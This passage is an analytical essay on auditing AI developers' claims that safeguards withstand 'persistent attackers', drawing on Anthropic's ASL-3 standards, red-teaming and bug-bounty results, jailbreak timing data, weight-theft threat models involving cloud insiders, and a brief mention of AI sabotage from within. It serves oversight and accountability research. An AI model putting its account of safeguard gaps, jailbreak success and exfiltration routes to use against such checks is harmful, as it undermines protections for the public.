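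The meaning of the label also affects the cost of the test. To support a 10 per cent limit, testers need about 28 clean hours for every hour the attacker spends. For an attacker who spends 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, that is 57,000 hours, or 28 people testing full-time for a year. A developer that pays for the testing therefore has a reason to define the attacker as less persistent.

### How many attackers?

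The promise also refers to "a persistent attacker", but a popular chat service may face thousands. If 1,000 people spend 20 hours each, and each has a 2 per cent chance of success, about 20 of them could succeed. If a single success would be a disaster, the safeguard has to stop all of them. With five such people, the chance that at least one succeeds could be just under the 10 per cent threshold, and a sixth would take it over. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the promise covers each attacker separately or all of them together.

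Attackers also differ in patience. Clymer and colleagues allow for this in their example safety case by using a distribution of the time people are willing to spend instead of a single figure. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 attackers give up after 20 hours, 90 after 200 hours and 10 after 2,000. The upper limit is then about 43 successes, and the 100 most patient people account for 25 of them. An auditor who considered only the typical attacker would miss more than half of the possible successes.

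In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how a small test can miss failures that appear once a model handles far more requests. They estimated each request's chance of producing a harmful answer, since a request that almost always gets a safe answer may occasionally get a harmful one. They then used the highest chances in a small sample to forecast the highest chance in a larger one. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

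This method gets more information from a clean test than a pass or fail result does. But it assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, and the misuse experiments covered only attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers. A developer using it would still have to decide whose requests to imitate.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes a constant success rate, attackers as skilled as the testers, and independent attempts.

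The rate may not be constant, because people learn. If 150 testers spend 20 hours each, the total is 3,000 hours, but no tester has worked for more than 20. The test then provides no direct evidence about someone with a month's practice, and the limits for 200 and 2,000 hours could be much too low. The limits could also be too high if people try their best ideas first and then run out.

Better records of testing can help here. Clymer and colleagues plot how many harmful requests each tester has got the model to fulfil over time. They grade each answer from 0 to 1, so their curves can show progress even when nobody has found a full jailbreak. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses a similar curve to show how the chance of finding a jailbreak grows as testers try more strategies.

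The table assumes that attackers and testers are equally skilled, and its limits change considerably if they aren't. If attackers work five times as fast as the testers, the limit for 20 hours rises from 2 to almost 10 per cent, and the limit for 200 hours from 18 to 63 per cent. If the testers are better than the attackers, the table overstates the danger. Kasirzadeh points out that red-teaming depends heavily on the testers' expertise and creativity, which may not match those of malicious actors. Hours are also a poor measure of effort when an attacker uses software that sends requests all night.

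Even the number of hours may be uncertain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated total red-teaming time partly from testers' own reports, which it acknowledged might be too high. If testers had actually worked only 1,500 of the 3,000 hours in the hypothetical example, the upper bound on the success rate would double.

Independence can fail among the attackers or among the testers. If one of the 1,000 attackers posts a universal jailbreak online, all of them can use it, so there could be 1,000 successes instead of 20. Clymer and colleagues treat misuse attempts as independent in their main model but separately simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. In their illustrative run, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit, so a developer that responds within one month would be in time. A one-month response wouldn't protect against harms that an attacker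 can cause within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats for future work.

Testers who repeat each other's ideas add hours but little evidence. If the 3,000 hours contained only 1,000 hours of distinct effort, the limit for a 200-hour attacker would rise from 18 to 45 per cent.

The word "persistent" suggests something about time but nothing about skill, tools or sharing, so an auditor can't use it to judge whether any of these assumptions is reasonable.

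### Four ways an open term defeats an audit

Instead of defining the attacker term, a developer could publish a detailed test report. The report would give the number of testers, their skills and tools, the hours each spent, the rule for judging success, and every result. This would solve some, but not all, of the problems caused by leaving the term undefined.

If a developer doesn't define "persistent", no result can count as a breach, because the developer can always reply that a successful attacker was more than "persistent". A test report can't fix this, since it records what the testers did and not what the developer would accept as failure. The developer could promise that people like its testers will fail for at least 200 hours, but that promise would define the term.

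The meaning of the attacker term can also change after the test. Suppose the developer's safety team assumes an attacker would spend up to 200 hours, and a tester succeeds at hour 150. Managers may then sincerely decide that few real criminals would continue past 100 hours, and conclude that the safeguard has passed. The term had a clear meaning at each stage, but the test result influenced which meaning the company used.

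*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) recommends pre-registration, which means recording the questions, measures and criteria for success before anyone knows the results. A test report, however detailed, can fix the problem only if it includes a dated plan, written before the results were known, that states the pass mark.

The same shift in meaning can happen gradually as technology improves. Brundage and co-authors want audit findings to include their assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. If a new tool lets people do in 20 hours what used to take 200, an auditor can see that a finding about 200-hour attackers should be rechecked, but it is much harder to tell when a finding about "persistent" attackers has expired.

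Readers also cannot compare two companies' claims if both use an undefined term for the attacker. Suppose testers fail to break one company's safeguards in 3,000 hours and another's in 600, and both companies say that their safeguards withstand persistent attackers. Detailed test reports solve this problem best, because readers can ignore the term and choose their own attacker. For an attacker who spends 20 hours, the upper limit on the chance of success is 2 per cent at the first company and almost 10 per cent at the second.

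The comparison is fair only if the testers were similarly skilled and the companies ran and scored the tests in similar ways. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts could reverse the ranking of two attacks, so reporting only total hours could still mislead readers.

Finally, an auditor may certify the developer's judgement. The auditor asks what "persistent" means, the developer answers "20 hours", and the auditor checks the test records and signs. The public then hears that an independent auditor found the safeguards can withstand persistent attackers, although the developer made the most important decision, which was how to define "persistent". The IAASB tells auditors to consider who selected the criteria and how much room there is for bias in applying them. Brundage and co-authors argue that auditors should be free to set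 their own measures and criteria, and not merely validate a company's chosen approach.

But an auditor who chooses 200 hours instead has only replaced the developer's judgement with their own. Another firm might choose 50 hours, and developers could hire whichever firm interprets the term most leniently.

A detailed test report partly solves this problem by showing readers what the auditor accepted. The auditor could also perform an agreed-upon procedures engagement, reporting factual findings without drawing a conclusion. For example, it might report that 40 testers spent 3,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. Readers could apply their own definition of persistence to those facts, but nobody would have confirmed that the developer kept its promise.

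## Did Anthropic's protections against model theft meet their stated bar?

Anthropic's promise to protect its model weights is a good test case because the company partly defined the attackers. It listed which ones its ASL-3 Security Standard should stop and which it need not. Anthropic activated the standard in May 2025. Six months later, a critic argued publicly that the company was probably not meeting it, and two Anthropic employees replied. The published evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic was meeting the standard.

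### Which thieves the standard covered

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The requirement applied once a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

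Anthropic put these groups in scope:

- hacktivists, criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime groups
- terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
- internal employees
- state-sponsored programs that use broad, untargeted techniques

It put these out of scope:

- state-sponsored programs that specifically target Anthropic, for example by inventing a new kind of attack or compromising an insider
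- about ten non-state actors that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about

An auditor can apply these lists more easily than a phrase like "sophisticated attackers". A criminal gang is clearly in scope, and a foreign intelligence service that singles out Anthropic is clearly not. The figure of about ten is harder to apply, because Anthropic did not name the ten and it is unclear whether the number is a limit or an estimate. If thirty groups had the ability, Anthropic could argue that all thirty were out of scope, while a critic could argue that twenty of them were in scope.

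Anthropic excluded these attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. It did not argue that they were too strong to stop, so the justification for excluding them depends on those tests.

To show that it met the standard, Anthropic had to map the threats, follow recognised security frameworks, plan audits, and document how models hosted by partners would meet the same criteria. None of these requirements depends on the outcome of an attempt to steal the weights. The separate ASL-3 standard for deployment is stricter on this point because it calls for red-teaming that shows attackers are highly unlikely to succeed. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decision on both standards.

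### The change eight days before activation

Anthropic activated its stronger ASL-3 protections on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could not rule this out. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard by rewriting a footnote.

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) to have controls against "most insider risk", excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic called this "a minor revision" in its public changelog.

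Anthropic distinguished basic from sophisticated insiders by their access, not their skill. A basic insider "does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights", while a sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request time-limited access. An expert hacker in the sales department would therefore be a basic insider, and a new engineer who knows nothing about hacking would be a sophisticated one if the job involved those systems.

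Access is sensible to measure because an auditor can check it against company records far more easily than skill. But the definitions overlap, since an engineer who could request access but doesn't have it today fits both. Anthropic also didn't explain which systems "process model weights". The phrase could mean a few machines that store the weights or every server that runs the model, so outsiders could not tell whether the exclusion covered a few dozen employees or most of the technical staff.

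For weapons, Anthropic worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It reasoned that the relatively few employees who could steal the weights did not change that risk much. For automated research, it worried that an AI system might sabotage the company from within, which it said generally doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

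The argument about weapons is reasonable if a thief keeps the model private, but weaker if the thief publishes or resells the weights, because one theft could then give many people a copy without safeguards. Critics similarly noted that people might steal a valuable model for reasons unrelated to weapons, and that it could then spread.

They also objected that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic still promised to stop organised cybercrime groups, which presumably includes a group using an engineer's stolen password, since its members aren't insiders. But if a defence can't stop the engineer, it probably can't reliably stop someone logged in as the engineer.

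The timing led some critics to suspect that Anthropic had lowered the bar because it could not meet the old one. It is also possible that Anthropic met the old bar with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. Anthropic has not published anything that would show which explanation is right.

### What Anthropic published as evidence

The main public evidence is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes some of more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. This control applies to people Anthropic had just excluded from the attackers its standard covered, so the exclusion did not necessarily leave the weights unprotected against them.

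Anthropic also limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model's weights are very large, so a low enough limit gives the company time to notice a theft. If the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second (both invented figures), copying them would take more than eleven days. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and expected them to become low enough over time.

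Other controls block unapproved software on staff computers and require extra review of sensitive code. Anthropic listed several security certifications and reported that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or related tasks. The standard anticipated 5 to 10 per cent, and this staffing figure is one of the few that an outsider can compare with it directly.

The report contains much less about whether the controls work. Outside experts had audited an early design and made what Anthropic called important suggestions, but the company did not name the experts or say whether they considered the final controls adequate. It mentioned simulated attacks without giving their results. It also said it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, but not how many remained or how serious they were. Anthropic had good reason to withhold a list of open exceptions, which would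 help thieves, but an auditor's overall verdict would have revealed much less.

Anthropic wrote that it believed its misuse safeguards met the standard. The part on security matches measures to each criterion but has no equivalent statement that the company was highly protected against the listed groups, although activating the standard implied that it was.

Anthropic also described the exclusions more broadly in the report than in the policy. In the report, it put all "advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors" out of scope, along with nation-state attackers. A very capable criminal gang outside the ten or so excluded groups is in scope under the policy but arguably out of scope under the report. An auditor should follow the policy, because Anthropic made its commitment there.

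### Are cloud companies outsiders or insiders?

Anthropic runs Claude partly on computers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this put the company in breach of its policy. His argument has four steps:

1. Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams and made no exception for those of its cloud providers.
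2. Claude is available in so many cloud regions that its weights are probably in many ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive at a cloud company approved a theft, the company's espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

For the last step, Habryka pointed to a paper in which Anthropic described how to protect a model on machines that someone else controls. He wrote that most of those measures were not yet standard in data centres.

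Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, replied that the attack Habryka described was out of scope because of the May change. Both answers can be true, because a cloud company could apply every required control against outside thieves while its own executives could still get around them.

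Habryka took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, or at most its contractors. Karnofsky thought the word naturally included people at partner companies, and found a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that seemed to support him. He argued that securing a model against anyone with authorised access raises similar problems whoever employs them, and that Anthropic has its own reasons to keep that group small and vetted. Another participant searched RAND's report on securing model weights and found that its discussions of insider threats almost always mention only employees, though one passage gives employees as an example of insiders.

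Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people would count as sophisticated insiders under Karnofsky's definition. He and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he had meant only people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He said he didn't know, "even after asking around", why the footnote referred to access to systems.

That reply brought many cloud employees back into scope. The table shows how three readings treat people who help a cloud company's espionage team.

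| Person helping the team | Insiders are Anthropic staff only (Habryka) | Insiders include partner staff with access to the systems | Insiders include partner staff with authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer who can request access to the weights | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Cloud employee with authorised access to the weights | In scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
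| Cloud technician who can reach the machines but has no authorised access to the weights | In scope | Out of scope | In scope |

On Habryka's reading, a cloud company technician who steals and sells the weights, acting alone, does not clearly belong to any group on either list, because this person is neither an internal employee nor part of an espionage team.

### Words, undisclosed facts and untested defences

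Habryka has the better argument about the wording. Anthropic attached the footnote on insiders to the words "internal employees" and justified the May change by citing the small number of "employees" who might be capable of theft. It covered partners' environments under a separate criterion. Google and Amazon could conceivably be among the ten or so excluded non-state actors, but Habryka pointed out that the attack he had in mind wouldn't need zero-days, and that if those two companies counted, it would be hard to keep the total near ten.

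Under version 2.2, if the text was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer and aim to clarify the wording in the next update. It could therefore have adopted Karnofsky's reading and considered itself compliant, and an auditor would have had to decide whether to accept that. Neither employee mentioned such a ruling in the discussion.

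Karnofsky's stronger argument was about what the standard was for. At this level of capability, he was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups, and thought it was enough to be secure against most opportunistic attackers. He also doubted that any cloud company had a team for stealing from its partners. Habryka agreed that an attempt was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider one worthwhile within a year at about 6 per cent. But he argued that Anthropic had promised to withstand espionage teams and had not limited the promise to teams with little motive. The low chance of an attempt may make weak security acceptable, but it has no bearing on whether that security could withstand one.

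Once Karnofsky had explained what he meant by access, much of the remaining disagreement was about facts. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against cloud employees who could reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights, though he said that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners. Habryka thought such protection unlikely. To decide between them, an outsider would need to know who at each cloud company had authorised access, whether the weights were encrypted while the model was running, and how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls. Anthropic had published only a list of controls that partners must have, including protections against insider threats, audit logs and approval for access.

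Even with that information, someone would have to check whether the protections work. Another commenter defended them by citing Nitro, a system Amazon designed to give its employees no way to read customers' data. NCC Group, a security company, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such systems, and that a "mildly sophisticated" team could probably get the weights from a typical rack of machines running Claude.

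The review is better evidence than either side's intuition, but it covers one provider, and nobody in the discussion cited a test on machines running Claude. An independent team could run one by taking full physical control of such a machine and trying to extract the weights within a fixed time. If the team failed, Habryka's case would be much weaker under any definition of "insider". Whether a successful extraction meant Anthropic had broken its promise would depend on the definition.

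Habryka therefore showed that the policy, on its most natural reading, covered a threat Anthropic's staff believed they had excluded. He did not show that the protections would fail, and his "probably" rests on general knowledge of data centres. Anthropic has not published the checks behind its assurances.

### After the standard

Habryka's preferred fix was an explicit exception for major cloud providers. Failing that, he suggested that Anthropic replace the word "insider" or at least define it. Karnofsky said he would argue for clarifying or revising the wording in the next version. But he had come to doubt that the policy should contain so much detail, because it is hard to know in advance which measures will reduce risk most.

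The next version, 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect in February 2026. Anthropic's changelog contains no clarification of whether cloud staff are insiders, either for that version or for the updates through May. The current policy makes clear that insiders can be as senior as the chief executive, but not whether they must work for Anthropic.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are now the main place where it names the attackers to be stopped. It put its own concrete security plans into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are meant to be "ambitious, yet achievable". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now promises only to make a good argument and decides for itself what counts as one.

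An auditor can still check whether Anthropic meets a goal in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, but meeting the goal does not guarantee that any particular thief would fail. Anthropic says it redacted the public version partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. Its full-time employees, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on changes to the policy, receive the full text.

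## Have misuse safeguards been shown to hold against persistent attackers?

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which covers misuse, on the same day as the security standard. Anthropic had to show that its safeguards were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability, using seven criteria it had set. The fullest description of the attacker is in the red-teaming criterion, which required tests showing that "threat actors with realistic access levels and resources" were highly unlikely to consistently get information that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe.

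Anthropic put no figures on "persistent" or "realistic". In a footnote, it said it was not trying to set the number of hours, the level of access or the pass mark. It explained that a principled pass mark depends on how well the company monitors its users and how fast it fixes jailbreaks.

A jailbreak that takes 50 hours to find matters less if the company fixes it the next day than if it stays open for a month, which is a good reason to wait before setting the pass mark. But that reason doesn't apply to how long the attackers work or what access they have. Anthropic could have promised that people with ordinary accounts would attack the safeguards for, say, 5,000 hours, and then set the pass mark once it knew how quickly it could respond.

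### How Anthropic argued that it met the standard

In making its case in the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that people could reasonably interpret the standard in several ways and chose a "largely qualitative" interpretation. Under this interpretation, it would identify the most likely ways for AI to help individuals make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and put "significant obstacles" in their way.

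Anthropic rejected two stricter readings of the policy, one requiring it to guard against every path to harm, however unlikely, and the other requiring its safeguards to be 100 per cent effective. It pointed out that the policy also requires quick repairs, which makes sense only if some attacks get through. This is a convincing argument against demanding perfection, but it is much weaker against the many intermediate readings, such as one requiring that a funded team with three months to work should usually fail.

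The standard uses "persistent" to describe attempts at misuse, while the report mostly uses it to describe the help an attacker needs. Anthropic expected that a non-expert would require "substantial and persistent guidance", meaning dozens of questions over weeks or months. An attacker might need one kind of persistence without the other. Someone might spend 200 hours finding a jailbreak and need it for only an afternoon, or copy one from a website in a minute and use it for months.

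Anthropic gave priority to universal jailbreaks that were publicly known and left the model's abilities largely intact, because anyone could find universal jailbreaks for most AI models with an internet search. It considered attackers unlikely to use other routes, including finding their own jailbreak, buying one, or exploiting an exemption that Anthropic grants to vetted customers.

Anthropic reasoned that a private jailbreak would give lasting help only to someone who found it well before bounty hunters and other testers did. This assumes that different people tend to find the same weaknesses. If a system has many unrelated weaknesses, an attacker could keep using one that bounty hunters haven't found, even as they report others.

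Anthropic also forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or about 37 to 73 days a year.

Those interruptions are a serious obstacle for an attacker who needs help every day for months, but an attacker who could get everything in a single day would only have to wait. If each day were independent of the last, the chance of at least one open day in a month would be 96 per cent or more at the forecast rates. Open days probably cluster, because a jailbreak keeps working until someone fixes it, so the wait could be longer.

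Anthropic said it was unsure whether a non-expert could get a useful plan in a short session. It provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis, though it believed its safeguards reduced them too.

The forecast is easier to check than the standard because it concerns jailbreaks that anyone can find by searching. An outsider could log the days on which one worked. The forecast is also the closest the public report comes to meeting another of the seven criteria, that Anthropic specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk was acceptable.

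### Who played the attacker?

Anthropic reported four tests in which people took the attacker's part.

| Test | Attackers and time | What they faced | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier trial | 405 invited red-teamers, more than 3,000 hours in all | An early version of the classifiers | Answers to most target questions, about as detailed as an unguarded model's | Nobody succeeded |
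| Public challenge | Volunteers, 339 of whom got past the first question | Another early version, with a grader that scored each answer | Passing answers to eight questions on chemical weapons | Four succeeded, after 50 hours on average |
| Bug bounty | Invited hunters, paid $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak | Updated classifiers, first on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and then on Claude Opus 4 | A jailbreak that worked across a set of test questions | With other red-teaming, "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" |
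| Novice trial | Eight people with science or engineering backgrounds but no biology, up to 16 hours each | A guarded model, plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak | A better plan for obtaining a virus than people with only internet search produced | No significant difference |

The first trial gives the strongest negative result, but its 3,000 hours were spread over 405 invited people, which averages about seven hours each, or somewhat more if some of them never took part. It is therefore weak evidence of whether the safeguards would hold against one person who keeps attacking them for a month.

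Some persistent attackers succeeded in the public challenge. Four people answered all eight questions, and each needed at least an estimated 33 hours. This supports the claim that skilled people took about a working week to find a universal jailbreak, but not the claim that persistent attackers fail.

The average of 50 hours can understate the effort needed per success, because it covers only the people who succeeded. Suppose the other 335 people who passed the first question had each spent ten hours (an invented figure). That would make 3,550 hours for four successes, or nearly 900 hours per success. The 900-hour figure is more relevant to the threat from a crowd of average attackers, while the 50-hour figure is more relevant to a particular skilled attacker.

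The challenge was also easier than real misuse in one respect, because contestants got feedback from a grader on whether their answers were good enough. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. A real attacker without expert knowledge would struggle to distinguish a correct answer from a plausible mistake. Even contestants who had answered seven questions took at least three more hours on the last, so their methods did not automatically work on new questions.

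#### Does a jailbreak leave the model useful?

Anthropic argued that successful jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse. In the public challenge, graders counted the relevant details in each answer. The average scores for passing jailbroken answers, summed over the eight questions, came to 69 per cent of the total for an unguarded model. Anthropic described the unguarded scores as consistently much higher, but on one question the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher, at 4.8 against 4.4.

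This comparison is weak evidence of how good an answer an attacker could eventually get. Anthropic noted that contestants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark, which probably explains much of the gap, whereas a real attacker would have good reason to continue.

The novice trial is more informative. Anthropic divided 24 people equally into three groups and asked them to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, one had an unguarded model, and one had the guarded model with the jailbreak tool. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two, while the group with the jailbreak tool did about as well as the group with only internet search.

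This trial directly tested what a novice can do with a jailbreak from someone more skilled. But it covered only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that others would degrade the model as much. A trial with eight people in a group can easily miss a moderate benefit. Participants also had only 16 hours, while the threat Anthropic describes involves weeks or months of help.

#### What the bounty pays for

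Anthropic calculated that its top reward was worth $520 an hour to a skilled bug bounty hunter who needed 50 hours to win it. The smallest reward would come to $30 an hour for the same amount of work. Both figures assume the hunter succeeds. A hunter with a one-in-ten chance of winning the top reward could expect $52 an hour.

These sums roughly indicate which attackers the bounty hunters resemble. Hunters have little reason to keep working once the effort costs more than the reward, but a group that values a jailbreak at $200,000 may continue long afterwards. Anthropic recognised this problem and planned to watch black markets for signs that universal jailbreaks were worth more than it paid.

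The pool of bounty hunters was also limited. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes inviting researchers to attack classifiers the company had not yet deployed. The program began with people from an earlier bounty, and others could apply. Anthropic's safeguards report does not give the number of hunters or the hours they worked, so the "small number" of jailbreaks they helped to find could reflect strong defences or modest effort.

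#### Replayed attacks and fast repairs

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also ran automated tests. In one, it replayed attacks that had worked during earlier bounty testing. The classifiers from the first trial blocked 93.1 per cent and the new ones blocked 98.3 per cent, so the share that got through fell by about three-quarters. In another, Anthropic applied known jailbreak methods to 25 biology questions, producing about 10,000 examples, and the new classifiers blocked 99.7 per cent.

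These results are a sensible check that the new version had not become weaker against old attacks. They provide little evidence about persistent attackers, because the list of prompts was fixed and persistent attackers change their approach after each failure.

The same limitation applies to Anthropic's evidence on repairing safeguards. Researchers split about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date, used a language model to write variations on the earlier attacks, and trained the classifiers on those variations. They then tested the classifiers against the later attacks. The attack success rate fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days.

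The repaired classifiers wrongly blocked 21.5 per cent of one set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9 per cent before the repair. Anthropic thought that adding more examples of harmless questions to the training data could fix this. More importantly, the people who wrote the later attacks were not attacking the repaired classifiers. The experiment therefore shows that a repair can stop attacks similar to those already seen, but it does not show how long a person would take to get past the repair.

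A fast response also helps only after Anthropic has noticed a jailbreak. The company said it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that more fundamental weaknesses might take weeks or months to address. Anthropic can begin responding almost immediately to a jailbreak posted on a public forum, but if the owner keeps it private, the response may not begin until Anthropic's monitoring detects the misuse.

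### Did Anthropic claim more than it had tested?

When Anthropic activated the standard, it wrote that it believed its measures made the company robust to persistent attempts to misuse the model's capabilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This claim was broader than the evidence in several ways.

One problem is that the public challenge was about chemical weapons, while the classifiers Anthropic first deployed covered only biological ones. When Claude Opus 4 launched, requests for help with a nerve agent were therefore covered only by the model's trained refusals and Anthropic's older protections. Anthropic said it was considering extending the classifiers to some of the other weapons.

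Another limitation is that the two largest human trials tested earlier classifiers than those deployed. The deployed classifiers were smaller and had to block fewer legitimate requests by mistake, and Anthropic warned that both changes might make the system less robust than the trials suggested. The bounty, which tested updated classifiers, produced some successful attacks.

The largest problem is the kind of attacker tested. Anthropic had good evidence that most people would give up or fail within a few days, and some evidence that one jailbreak was of little use to novices. But it had no published test against a skilled team working for months, and the four challenge winners, who came closest to being such a team, got past the safeguards.

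A narrower claim would have fit the evidence. Anthropic could have said that universal jailbreaks for its biological safeguards had become much harder to find, that skilled people could still find them in roughly 30 to 50 hours on a related system, and that it expected to close most of them within days. The safeguards report includes much of this. But it is the sentence about persistent attempts that corresponds to the company's promise, and readers who saw only that sentence would probably have assumed the result was stronger.

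### How long did government experts need?

Both developers and the UK AI Security Institute have timed these attacks. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its staff found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. They also found that the expert time needed to break biological safeguards rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by institute researcher Davies (2025), gives the underlying times to break the safeguards, which rose from about 10 minutes for the older model to 7 hours for the newer one. An expert would probably break only the older model's safeguards in an hour but would probably break both models' safeguards in a week.

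The institute's attackers were professionals at breaking safeguards, so their success is strong evidence that safeguards in late 2025 did not stop determined experts. A novice working alone would presumably take far longer, though the institute's figures do not show how much longer. A novice could also copy an expert's method.

The time to a first success is also a noisy measure. If the seven hours came from a single search, and the chance of success were the same in every hour, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. Timing several independent teams as they attack the same model would give a much better estimate.

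The seven hours and the 50 hours in Anthropic's public challenge are not usefully comparable, because the attackers, questions, pass marks and systems all differed.

Safeguards can also vary widely within a single model. Davies said that his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests, a 30-fold difference. A claim that "the model" resists persistent attackers would leave out the weaker safeguards. Davies also reported that models with openly available weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and that a model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance. He attributed improvements in resistance to developers' effort and investment, so a developer cannot assume that a more capable model will be harder to break.

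The UK government announced these findings in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* and described the change between model generations as a "roughly 40-fold improvement". It also said that every system remained vulnerable and that protection varied across companies. The figure compares two models on one kind of misuse, but readers could still easily take it as an industry-wide trend.

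### What attacker do Meta's pass marks imply?

Meta is unusual in publishing minimum scores for its safeguards. Its example for models with dangerous chemical or biological abilities uses BioTIER, a set of questions about information that could support the development of biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, or at least 40 per cent under a "typical adversarial attack portfolio".

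Suppose the test has 100 questions and the portfolio contains ten attacks. The model could then give unsafe answers to up to 20 of the questions when someone simply asks them. How many it could answer unsafely under attack depends on how Meta adds up the results, and Meta's wording allows at least three methods.

- **Each attack separately:** Every attack must leave at least 40 questions safe, so the most effective one could get unsafe answers to 60.
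- **The average:** One attack could get unsafe answers to all 100 questions, provided that the other nine each left about 45 safe.
- **All attacks together:** A question counts as safe only if it withstands all ten attacks, and at least 40 questions must do so.

On the first two readings, the implied attacker chooses one well-known method and gives up if it doesn't work. Someone who tried several methods could get many more unsafe answers. If each method failed on 40 per cent of the questions, independently of the others, trying five would get unsafe answers to about 99 questions out of 100. Real methods tend to fail on the same questions, so the true number would be lower, but probably still well above the 60 that a single method would get.

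The third reading implies a more patient attacker, who tries everything on the list but invents nothing new. Neither attacker closely matches the "competent, incentivized adversaries" Meta says it has in mind when testing safeguards, because Meta assumes they have state-of-the-art techniques.

The 40 per cent mark is also low enough for a model to pass despite a universal jailbreak. On the first reading, an attack that got unsafe answers to 60 out of 100 questions would count as a universal jailbreak if the answers were detailed enough.

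Meta calls the thresholds illustrative and says it may raise them for more capable models or riskier releases. It also promises to work towards models that consistently refuse under the best known attacks. A model that only just reached 40 per cent might therefore fail Meta's wider review.

The marks are still easier to audit than "robust to persistent attempts", because anyone with the questions, the list of attacks and a rule for adding up the results could run the test and report a failure. An auditor could then say that the model had reached 40 per cent under those attacks. To say that it resists competent adversaries, the auditor would need evidence from people free to devise their own attacks.

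### The November 2026 release pause

More recently, in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that, among other voluntary steps, the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

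In that passage, Amodei does not identify the attacker the classifiers must stop or explain how Anthropic measured the shortfall. He could mean that the company now expects stronger attackers, because a more capable model is worth more to them. He could also mean that the attackers are the same but each success would do more harm, so fewer successes are acceptable. Anthropic would need testers with more skill in the first case, and many more hours of testing with its existing testers in the second.

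The pause is still meaningful evidence that Anthropic was applying a standard strict enough to delay a release, because a company gains little by inventing a failure that holds up its own products. An undefined standard can affect what a company does if its managers take it seriously.

Outsiders can't judge how far the classifiers fell short or whether Anthropic ends the pause at the right time. Suppose experts needed 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak before the pause and 200 hours after it. Resuming releases and waiting longer would both be consistent with what Amodei wrote.

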